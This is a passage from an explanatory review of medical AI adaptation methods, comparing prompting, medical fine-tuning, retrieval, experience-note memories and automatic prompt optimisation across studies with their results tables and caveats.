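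A year later OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) report that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five worked examples lowered the score. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and voting over several runs helped on every benchmark. OpenAI had in effect trained the model to write out its reasoning, which had been Medprompt's most valuable step. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the result, since o1-preview also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7% on the same questions.

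Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models in July and August 2025 on 104 harder multiple-choice questions about radiology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of them. The last two columns show the results when models also received text from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, after one search or a series of searches.

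| Model | No search | One search | Several searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46 | 53 | 62 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 71 | 75 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 76 | 73 | 83 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 72 | 75 | 79 |
| GPT-5 (general) | 82 | 80 | 88 |
| o3 (general) | 86 | 85 | 88 |

MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, beat the original at both sizes without a search. Med42, a medical model from the Llama 3 family, did slightly worse than the newer general Llama 3.3. The strongest general models beat all the medical ones by at least 10 points without a search, though they are probably much larger. So medical training can improve a model of a given size, but a hospital that is free to use the strongest general model may gain nothing from a smaller medical one. All these models date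 from 2025 or earlier. Small differences in score mean little because one question is worth about a point.

### Medical training and retrieval in small models

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) reports a larger and more controlled test of the smallest pair in the table, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. Both models answered all 1,273 MedQA questions, with and without retrieved passages. Each model answered every question three times and the majority answer counted, though the three answers almost always agreed.

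| Model | Correct without passages | Correct with passages | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 | 145 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 | 148 |

Medical training raised scores by 6.8 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either model's score, and MedGemma, the medically trained model, scored 6 points higher without retrieved passages than Gemma did with them.

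Adding the passages changed whether Gemma was right on almost a quarter of the questions, but nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Some of these changes may come from the prompt itself, because the version with passages was worded slightly differently and warned that the passages might be irrelevant.

The choice of documents probably explains part of the result. Buskila searched the explanations attached to questions in MedMCQA, a collection of practice and past questions from Indian medical entrance exams. He left out the questions and their options so that the search could not return the answers. This made the test fair, but it limited the search to brief notes on other questions, whereas a hospital would use a textbook or a guideline. The search returned at least one passage 96% of the time, which shows only that similar text was available, and nobody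 checked how often the passages contained the information needed to answer the question. Even a relevant passage may not help much when the difficulty lies in combining a patient's symptoms and test results, as it often does in MedQA.

Both models ran in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits. Compression can lower accuracy by a few points, and it may not affect the two models equally. The test also used a MedGemma file that a member of the public had converted. Since both models have 4 billion weights, the test can't show whether retrieval would do better with a larger model.

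It is also unclear what MedGemma learned in its medical training. Buskila notes that either model may have seen MedQA questions before, and sees no reason to think that one benefited more. He does not examine whether Google trained MedGemma on similar exam questions. If it did, some of the 6.8-point difference would come from practice with that kind of question, as some of the gains in Yang and colleagues' experiments probably did. MedGemma's 10-point lead in radiology suggests that its training helped with more than the licensing exam, but the radiology test was also multiple-choice and much smaller.

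### One search or several

On the radiology questions, as on MedQA, a single search did little for medical models. The four medically tuned models that Wind and colleagues tested averaged 67% with or without it. A series of searches raised the average to 75%, and all four models improved. The improvement was statistically significant for the group, though not for any model alone, so retrieval still helped models that already had medical training.

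The successful method splits the search into parts. One model reduces the question to its key clinical terms. A supervising program starts a separate search of Radiopaedia for each of the four answer options, and a search that finds too little can be repeated with new terms. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, writes up the evidence for and against each option as a report with citations. Finally, the model under test reads the report and answers the question.

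The tested models received evidence that GPT-4o-mini had already digested, so part of the gain for the weakest ones may come from that step. The reports did contain useful information, since a radiologist who answered 51% of the questions correctly without help reached 68% after reading them. On a second set, 65 board-exam questions from Munich, the reports raised the average of all 25 models from 81% to 88%, but the gain for the medical models was no longer statistically significant.

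A radiologist also judged whether the retrieved text was relevant, by a strict standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. It passed for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those, the average of the 25 models rose from 68% to 81%. The following figures show how many of the 48 each model still got wrong:

| Model | Wrong despite relevant text, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27 |
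| Gemma 3 4B | 21 |
| MedGemma 4B | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 3 |
| o3 | 2 |

A model with 4 billion weights failed on around four in ten questions even when given the right material. This makes the two-by-two result less surprising and suggests that better documents would have solved only part of the problem. MedGemma made fewer such errors than Gemma at both sizes, so medical training may help a model both use medical text and answer without it.

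### Questions about a guideline

A doctor may want to know what a particular guideline recommends. A model can't work this out from a patient's symptoms if it has never learned the recommendation. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the German guideline for mouth cancer. They wrote 50 questions, 39 of them about specific facts in the guideline or the strength of its recommendations. Each model answered every question with and without the five best-matching passages from the guideline.

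Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer made none of the five models, graded the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer and flagged false claims. The grade measures agreement with the guideline's content, so an answer in different words can still earn full marks. It measures clinical correctness only to the extent that the guideline, which dates from 2021, is correct.

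| Model | Grade without guideline | Grade with guideline | Answers with false claims, without | Answers with false claims, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Retrieval nearly erased the differences between the models. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, scored higher with the guideline than GPT-5 did without it. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because their grades were already close to the top of the scale. On 25 further questions taken from the guideline's recommendations, every model, including GPT-5, gained significantly. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section without a search, its grade rose to 4.96, so imperfect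 searching had lowered its grade.

Vollmer and colleagues had planned for three surgeons to grade the answers without knowing which had used the guideline. But the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers had deleted all citations. The automated grades agreed closely with the surgeons', but both may favour the same kind of answer. A preference for longer answers can't explain the result, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264.

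The share of false claims depends heavily on who counts them. In an earlier round, the surgeons flagged false content in 1% to 10% of the unaided answers from four of these models and in 7% of answers from a GPT-5 system that had the guideline, so there was no sign of a tenfold drop. In the later round, the surgeons and the automated grader reported similar rates overall.

The study had no fine-tuned model, and the guideline stayed the same throughout. It therefore shows what the guideline's text adds to a general model, but not whether training on the same text would have done as well.

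### Fine-tuning and retrieval together

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, compared fine-tuning and retrieval using much the same information for both. The researchers built a searchable store of about 360 pages from patient leaflets and other guidance on recovery after surgery, and two experts wrote 600 questions with answers. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 450 of the pairs and used the rest to adjust the settings. For retrieval, they gave the model 20 passages with each question. Another system combined the fine-tuned model with retrieval.

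Three clinicians judged whether each answer was medically correct, and the majority decided. The results for the 120 questions about recovery were:

| System | Correct answers out of 120 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 102 | 85.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 109 | 90.8% |
| RAG | 110 | 91.7% |
| Fine-tuning and RAG | 116 | 96.7% |

Fine-tuning and RAG differed by one correct answer. The combined system correctly answered every question that RAG alone did, plus six more. But only the combined system's lead over the unmodified model was statistically significant, and 120 questions are too few to rank the three improved systems.

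The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 68% for the unmodified model and 91% to 97% for the others, but these figures exaggerate the benefit. They include 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which the systems were meant to refuse. Only the improved systems had instructions to refuse such questions, and the unmodified model answered all 30. These questions had also appeared among the examples used to adjust the settings, as had 20 questions about emergencies that count towards the 120 in the table. The improved systems had prescribed wording for the emergencies. Part of their lead therefore comes from better instructions.

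The clinicians were not told which system had written each answer, but they could probably recognise the unmodified model because its answers averaged 562 words, compared with 105 to 145 for the others. This difference also shows how easily instructions and 450 examples can change a model's style.

A comparison of five small open models had seemed to favour retrieval more clearly. Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Medical LLMs*, fine-tuned the models on 47,457 medical questions and answers, then tested fine-tuning, RAG and the combination on 75 questions. RAG beat fine-tuning in all five models on BLEU, which scores an answer by the short runs of words it shares with a reference answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU was 0.025 with fine-tuning and 0.163 with RAG. The combination had the highest BLEU in only one model, Phi 3.5 Mini.

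These scores don't measure clinical correctness. "Take this drug with food" and "Take this drug without food" share four of their five words but give opposite advice. Other scores in the study use embeddings to compare meaning. On one of these, which is designed to detect negation, fine-tuning beat RAG in two of the five models. No clinician graded any of the answers. The database that RAG searched contained the same answers used for training, so a model with RAG could score well by copying their wording. The researchers made only one pass through the training data, which may have put fine-tuning at a further disadvantage.

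Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, reviewed 35 studies from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that hybrid systems generally did best on complex tasks. But the 11 studies they classed as hybrid include systems other than fine-tuning with RAG. One system for recognising strokes combined LoRA with software tools and structured emergency notes. A liver cancer assistant combined image analysis, guideline retrieval and a prompt that led the model through three steps. High scores for such systems don't show which part produced them, or whether a simpler system would have done as well. The Mayo Clinic study is better evidence that the two routes complement each other, although its numbers are small.

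### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use the two routes for different jobs. In the review, fine-tuning worked best for narrow classification tasks with labelled cases. One fine-tuned Llama model learned to detect cancer from fragments of DNA in the blood, and a much smaller Japanese model learned to flag new strokes in radiology reports. No document states which combination of DNA fragments points to cancer, so a search would have little to find. RAG worked best for questions about guidelines and published research, where the answer is usually written down somewhere. This pattern is a sensible guide to which tasks suit each route, but Patel and colleagues compare different studies of different tasks, so it doesn't show which route would do better on the same task.

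The type of question also explains much of the disagreement about whether retrieval helps reasoning models. Patel and colleagues state that such models gain little or nothing from it, citing a study in radiation oncology. Yet they also report that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, rose from 78.9% to 94.7% with access to the European guideline on acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and related conditions. On the radiology questions of Wind and colleagues, the same model scored 82% without a search and 79% to 80% with one. A strong model can often reason from a description of a scan to a diagnosis, but it can't deduce what grade a committee gave a recommendation or what cut-off value the committee chose. The benefit also depends on how obscure the details are, since GPT-5's small gain on the first set of mouth cancer questions shows that a strong model's training may already cover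 much of a guideline.

Retrieval did best with documents that closely matched the questions. The heart guideline was a single document. Another successful system searched a 239-page set of guidelines and agreed with them on 95.5% of questions about testing for prostate cancer, while junior clinicians scored 74.1% even when they could look things up. In a study of 2,000 hospital cases, retrieval drew on 30 million research abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better without it. Those cases also differed from guideline questions in other ways, so the size of the collection may not be the only reason. In a German emergency department, searching by meaning introduced formal errors into 23% of responses, and doctors found a model without retrieval the most useful.

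How the documents are divided also matters, especially for small models. Retrieval from a store of sleep medicine texts lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 7.1%. The researchers then split the texts along the headings in their tables of contents and combined keyword search with search by meaning. This reversed the loss, and retrieval then improved accuracy by an average of 6.1% across the models tested.

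Retrieval seems to help mid-sized models most. Wind and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen 2.5 that differ mainly in size. A series of searches raised scores by 5 points for the version with 0.5 billion weights, 16 points for the one with 7 billion, and 8 points for the one with 70 billion. The smallest could make little use of the reports, and the largest depended on them less. The six largest models in the study made no statistically significant gain as a group, although DeepSeek-V3 rose from 76% to 86%. The pattern is irregular even within the Qwen family, where the version with 14 billion weights gained only 4 points, so size alone is a poor guide to how much retrieval will help.

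Differences between prompts can easily be as large as those between routes. In one study in the review, telling seven models to answer as an expert raised their average accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% on questions about preventing heart infections in dental patients. MedGemma gained about as much on MedQA from medical training. When the improved systems in a study get better instructions than the baseline, as they did in the Mayo Clinic study, researchers can therefore mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of new knowledge.

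The quality of the studies limits how well they can support any of these explanations. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 to be at high risk of bias, 9 at unclear risk and only 1 at low risk. The common faults were not testing on data from elsewhere, not checking whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and not fully reporting methods. Twenty-two of the studies used benchmarks or simulated cases, and only four tested a system prospectively. Results can differ considerably on data from elsewhere. The stroke system distinguished strokes from other conditions in 99.0% of cases from the data its developers had used, but in 95.5% and 79.1% of cases from two outside groups of patients.

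## Can notes written from past cases take the place of training?

No guideline lists the mistakes that a particular model tends to make. A model can collect that information itself by practising on cases with known answers and keeping notes. The procedure usually runs like this:

1. The model attempts a case without seeing the answer.
2. A program compares the attempt with the known answer.
3. The model rereads its reasoning next to the correct answer and writes a short lesson.
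4. The program stores the lesson under a label, such as the diagnoses it concerns.
5. When a similar case arrives, a search finds the lesson and places it in the context.
6. If later results show that the lesson is incomplete or harmful, the model revises it or the program deletes it.

Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, write this loop as a counterpart of training:

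$$C_{t+1} = f\big(C_t,\; g(\tau_t, r_t, C_t)\big)$$

$C_t$ is the set of notes after *t* updates, $\tau_t$ is the latest attempt, and $r_t$ is its result. The function *g* is the reflection on what went wrong, and *f* is the edit to the notes. Ordinary training uses calculus to find the direction in which to shift each weight, whereas this method relies on the model's own explanation, which can be vague or wrong. The notes can also have some of the same problems as training. Rewriting them after one odd failure can make them swing back and forth, and a fix for a new case can overwrite a lesson that worked.

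An experience note can compare two diseases that this model has confused and record how it did so, whereas a textbook passage usually describes one disease at a time and is the same for every reader.

### Notes on pairs of diagnoses

*MedExpMem* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such notes in radiology, with models that read images as well as text. The cases came from Eurorad, a teaching collection run by the European Society of Radiology. Each model first diagnosed 6,228 cases published before 2025. Whenever it was wrong, it read the expert discussion of the case and wrote a note. It then went through all the cases again with its notes. This second pass exposed answers that had been right by chance and notes that were incomplete or misleading.

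Every note concerns two diagnoses. The right-hand column below applies the main fields to the paper's own example, a fetus with a brain malformation called Dandy–Walker and cystic kidneys:

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Differentials | The pair, which also serves as the search key | Goldston vs. Meckel–Gruber |
| Confusions | Why the two look alike | Both can involve the brain malformation and the cystic kidneys |
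| Discriminators | Findings that separate them | Extra fingers or toes, a sac of brain tissue at the back of the skull, cleft palate |
| Decision rule | What to conclude from those findings | If they are absent, favour Goldston |
| Error analysis | How the model went wrong | It looked only at the findings the two syndromes share |

The model diagnosed Meckel–Gruber syndrome without the note, but with it, the model identified what was missing and correctly chose Goldston syndrome. A program also files each note by hospital department and body region. For a new case, the model picks one or two of these sections, and the search returns up to ten notes whose pairs closely match the diagnoses under consideration.

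The test used 227 cases from 2025. The figures are percentages of those cases:

| Model | Correct without notes | Correct with notes | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.6 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 74.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.9 | 79.6 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0 | 71.0 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.0 | 77.5 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
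| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.1 | 67.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 72.2 | 74.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

All seven models improved, by 1.7 to 7.0 points, so the notes probably help, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the notes corrected about 22 answers and made about 11 correct ones wrong. If notes made no difference, an imbalance that large would still occur about one time in twelve. For the smallest Qwen model, they corrected about 19 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, which is hard to explain by chance. The test is too small to show that notes help one family of models more than another.

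It is also too small to show that notes beat published research. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 4.9 points with notes and 2.8 with three articles from PubMed, the database of medical papers, a difference of about five cases. A slightly stricter or looser search threshold reduced the gain from notes to between 3.2 and 3.5 points, so much of the lead depends on a setting that happens to work best on these test cases. The notes also draw on Eurorad's expert discussions, which the PubMed search did not include. Giving the model the original discussions would have shown whether rewriting them into pairs matters.

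Feng and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on the 6,228 cases. They consider fine-tuning impractical for hospitals because of privacy, computing costs and forgetting, and note that the medically trained Lingshu-7B did worse than the general Qwen3-VL-8B. But Lingshu is an older model with different training data, so we can't tell from its score what fine-tuning Qwen on the same cases would have achieved.

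### Practice in a simulated hospital

In the radiology test, the model had all the evidence from the start. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a hospital where a model playing the doctor has to interview a patient and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The 150,000 cases come from real hospital records. A program scores the diagnosis against the recorded diagnostic code, once for the broad category and once for the narrower subtype.

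They compared nine methods of learning from practice, one of them in two versions, using Qwen3-32B. None changed that model's weights. One method, SkillRL, normally includes training, but the researchers left that part out for this comparison. Offline methods write their notes from a fixed batch of practice cases, online methods update them as cases come in, and recursive methods also revise their own procedure for learning. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group, in percent:

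| Qwen3-32B | Correct category | Correct subtype |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 26.0 | 12.4 |
| Offline (Trace2Skill, SkillRL, MemRL, MedAgent-Zero) | 27.6–31.4 | 13.0–16.8 |
| Online (MemRL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE) | 30.4–33.4 | 19.3–20.6 |
| Recursive (Self-Taught Optimizer, Meta Context Engineering, MedRSI) | 28.4–31.4 | 16.4–17.8 |
| No notes, but all the evidence given at once | 35.0 | 21.6 |

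Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps one running document and revises it after every case, did best. It got less information from patients than before but ordered more of the useful tests, and it nearly matched the same model given all the evidence. Scores varied by several points between runs of 100 cases, so the ranking within each group means little.

The online methods used 1,000 practice cases and the offline methods used 5,000. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that online learning uses experience more efficiently, but the methods also differ in many other ways. Offline MemRL, which stores past cases with a score for how useful each has been, allows a cleaner comparison. Cutting its practice from 5,000 cases to 500 left its gain in subtype accuracy at 4.4 points but reduced its gain in category accuracy from 5.4 points to 0.5.

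Even GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, matched the recorded subtype in only 45.8% of cases with all the evidence. Hospitals can reasonably code the same patient in more than one way, so some of what the notes contain may be coding habits.

The notes were partly useful in a different simulated hospital, AIHospital. Six methods that had practised in ClinVerse all improved there by 0.3 to 8.4 points on F1, which combines the share of true diagnoses a model finds with the share of its suggestions that are right. However, a model that graded the quality of the consultations gave four of the six lower marks than before, and the methods with the largest diagnostic gains lost the most. In the opposite direction, two of three methods made Qwen3-32B less accurate in ClinVerse after practice on 406 AIHospital cases. The smaller number of cases may be one reason.

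### Notes written by another model

A hospital that changes models would want to keep its notes. To find out whether it could, Chen and colleagues gave MemRL memories built from one model's practice to other models. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model that practised | Model that used the memory | Category | Subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 5,000 cases | Qwen3-32B | +5.4 | +4.4 |
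| | Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | −8.2 | −4.2 |
| | GPT-5.6-Luna | −1.3 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, 500 cases | GPT-5.6-Luna | +4.7 | +4.4 |
| | Qwen3-32B | +5.8 | +6.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +0.8 | +8.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +1.8 | +11.8 |

Notes from the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna helped every model, even when drawn from a tenth as many cases. Notes from Qwen3-32B helped the two Qwen models but made GPT-4o-mini clearly worse. A model without notes already diagnoses some cases better than Qwen, and notes that repeat Qwen's mistakes can then make its diagnoses worse. Reusing old notes with a new, better model without retesting them would therefore be risky.

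### Rewriting the prompt

A model can also put its lessons into one standing prompt, as in Dingler's experiment with support tickets. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed the best-known automatic method for this:

1. Start with a simple prompt and run it on a few training cases.
2. Have a model read the prompt, the attempts and written feedback on them, such as an error message, and rewrite the prompt.
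3. Run the new prompt on the same few cases and discard it unless the score improves.
4. If it does improve, test the prompt on a larger validation set and add it to a pool.
5. Pick a prompt from the pool and repeat. At the end, use the one with the best average.

The choice in step 5 is unusual. GEPA keeps prompts that get the top score on at least one validation case, unless another prompt is at least as good on every case. A prompt that solves only one hard case can therefore be kept alongside one that solves ten easy cases, and its lesson may be useful later. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt.

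One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version filled most of a page and included advice to search for what the first article left out. In its example, the question is about a whole region but the first article covers only one parish, so the suggested search is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

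Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which trains the weights using scores for the model's own attempts. In the version they used, GRPO, the model makes *K* attempts at the same task, and each attempt *k* receives a score $r_k$. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how far it beat the group's average:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i$$

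If one attempt in four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, the successful one has *A* = 0.75 and the rest have −0.25. The results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, were:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 trials | GEPA | Trials for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
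| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer trials. The model rewriting GEPA's prompt could read why an attempt failed, while GRPO received only a number. This advantage of learning through text matters less when nobody can explain the failure. GRPO used LoRA in this comparison, and full fine-tuning gave a similar result. More trials might have helped GRPO, since other researchers run up to hundreds of thousands.

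These tasks mostly require a good procedure and few specialist facts. A smaller experiment came closer to testing domain knowledge. GPT-4o's programs for an unfamiliar AMD chip used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Retrieving passages from the technical manuals raised this to 16.3%. GEPA looked up relevant manual sections after errors and wrote a single prompt that raised it to 26.9%, with no retrieval during use. But GEPA practised on the same programming tasks that made up the test.

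Prompts can also transfer between models better than MemRL's memories did. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, by 9.0 points, while its prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised that score by 12.2. General advice on how to do a task may suit more models than records of how one model handled particular patients.

### Replications of GEPA

Later results are mixed. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA code on two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 5.6 points for DeepSeek and 7.6 for Qwen. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from writing answers in the form the scoring program required. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's score fell by 0.6 points, and GEPA kept the original prompt for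 Qwen. This HotpotQA task was narrower than the earlier one because the models were given the articles and did not have to search for them. The study did not include reinforcement learning.

Giummarra and colleagues also explain why a gain during the search can vanish afterwards. If a method tries *k* prompts that are no better than the original and keeps the one with the highest score on *n* cases, luck alone produces an apparent gain of roughly

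$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where σ is the spread of the differences between the two prompts from case to case. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 cases and a spread of 18.1 points, this comes to 3.8 points. The search had found a gain of only 1.3. A hospital with a few dozen reviewed cases could easily select a prompt that is no better than the one it had.

Lessons drawn from past tasks can be too specific to help with new ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA on an agent that works in a computer's command line. Its success rate on the first tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, but when new tasks were added to the test, it scored 54.5%, against 56.8% for the original agent. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained details that seemed to come from individual practice tasks. After a second round of practice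 that included the new tasks, the agent reached 72.7%. The researchers' own commercial method did better than GEPA at every stage. The percentages fit a test of only 22 tasks, each tried twice. If that was the test, the agent that scored 54.5% succeeded in just one fewer attempt than the original.

Results also depend on which attempts the model studies. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine versions of a search similar to GEPA's on five sets of questions. Learning only from failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, mostly because of one mathematics set. On graduate-level science questions, the same approach lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A fifth of the answers that had been right became wrong, perhaps because the model never saw what it had been doing well.

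### How notes mislead

A note that is correct for the case it came from can be wrong for another. For example, a model might retrieve a note recommending a full drug dose, based on patients with healthy kidneys, for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Notes can also conflict. In *GSEM*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that such problems can outweigh the benefits. They tested several memory methods on diagnosis, treatment planning and medical exam questions. With one, FLEX, the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B fell from 66.7% to 56.0%. The notes came from practice in diagnosis and treatment planning. FLEX slightly improved Qwen's treatment plans but greatly reduced its accuracy on the exam questions.

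The paper's own method, GSEM, raised the average to 69.2%. Each of its notes lists the conditions in which it applies and is marked as a recommendation or a warning. Before a note goes into use, the program tries it on other cases and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The score rises when cases handled with the note turn out well and falls when they don't.

Broad lessons seem the most dangerous. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that free-form lessons often helped with similar cases but did harm in cases just outside those where they applied, and that vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. It proposes treating a lesson as a hypothesis and keeping it only if it passes tests on similar, borderline and old cases. Some lessons are bad from the start. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent's lesson to stop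 troubleshooting and pass the problem on after three failed explanations, even when repairs were still possible. A right answer can also produce a bad lesson if the model reached it by faulty reasoning.

These errors can spread. An agent that follows a bad note produces a flawed record of its work, and may base its next note on that record. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), deleting the first note does not by itself remove its influence on later ones. In the experiments in *Hippo* (2026), performance rose at first as unedited notes accumulated, then declined until the agent did worse than with no notes. Retrieving too many notes at once can also lower accuracy, and it makes the context longer and more expensive to process.

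The harm is not inevitable. In one analysis in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), notes corrected 17 errors and introduced only 2.

### Notes and training on the same cases

Li, Du and Guo (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent*, come closest to a direct test. They used published reports of difficult and often rare diseases, and the model had to choose the diagnosis from a list of 200. The memory holds a limited number of recent cases. In the full system, called SEA, the model also condenses older cases into general rules, and reinforcement learning rewards it both for correct diagnoses and for keeping its memory small. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

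| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45.1% |
| Unmodified, with memory of recent cases | 42.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with memory of recent cases | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.3% |
| SEA: reinforcement learning that includes using the memory | 92.5% |

Training greatly improved this small model, while adding a memory it had not learned to use made it worse. Training the model to use its memory gave the best result, but the size of the added gain is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe this test as one in which no experience carries over between cases, so it is unclear what useful information the memory contained. The system also seems fragile, since accuracy fell to 47% when they removed the reward for keeping the memory small.

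In a second test, the models saw emergency-room cases one at a time and received the correct diagnosis after each, with their weights fixed. GPT-5.2 scored 53.2% without a memory and 69.4% with one. The Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on the earlier case reports scored 59.1%, and SEA scored 72.1%. A strong model can therefore gain a lot from notes without any training, and here it beat a small model that had training but no notes. The comparison favours notes in one respect, because they came from the same stream of emergency cases as the test, while the training cases did not. GPT-5.2 wasn't fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether notes or training would help it more.

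Li and colleagues also report how much each system improved between the first 10 cases and the first 100. GPT-5.2 gained 17 points with a memory, but it also gained 13 without one, when it had no way to learn from earlier cases. Most of the 17-point gain must therefore come from the cases themselves. The first ten may have been unusually hard, for instance.

ClinVerse offers a rougher comparison on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues trained it in the simulated hospital with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Its subtype accuracy rose 8.8 points, from 7.8% to 16.6%, and its category accuracy rose 5.4 points. The MemRL memory from GPT-5.6-Luna's 500 cases had raised the same model's subtype accuracy by 8.3 points and its category accuracy by 0.8. The subtype gains are close, but the memory came from a much stronger model. After training, Qwen3-8B also obtained less than half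 as much information from patients and relied more on tests, which a score based mainly on the final diagnosis would not reveal.

Notes and training both depend on someone supplying the correct answer. In the emergency-room test, that answer was available immediately, but in a real department the confirmed diagnosis may arrive days later, end up in another ward's records, or never arrive.

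## How easily can each kind of knowledge be revised?

Unlike a stream of patients, a guideline revision gives a hospital a date and a written list of changes. The model still has to apply each change in every answer that depends on it. After the 2025 edition of the urology guideline, for example, a model should stop offering sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer but keep offering it for the breast cancers for which it is still approved.

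The hospital needs test questions before it changes anything. A useful set for this revision would cover:

- a patient whose metastatic bladder cancer has progressed after platinum-based chemotherapy, described in several different ways
- a patient with one of those breast cancers, for whom the drug is still an option
- what the 2024 edition recommended, which has not changed
- unrelated medical questions and everyday tasks, such as summarising a letter.

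### The revision as text

1. Find every copy of the old advice, including fixed prompts, worked examples and experience notes.
2. Replace the 2024 table with the 2025 one. Put the edition and the relevant patient group next to each recommendation.
3. Add a line stating that the guideline no longer lists sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer, and why.
4. Delete the old passages from the search index, compute embeddings for the new ones, and clear any stored answers.
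5. Run the test questions, and check which passages the search returned as well as what the model answered.

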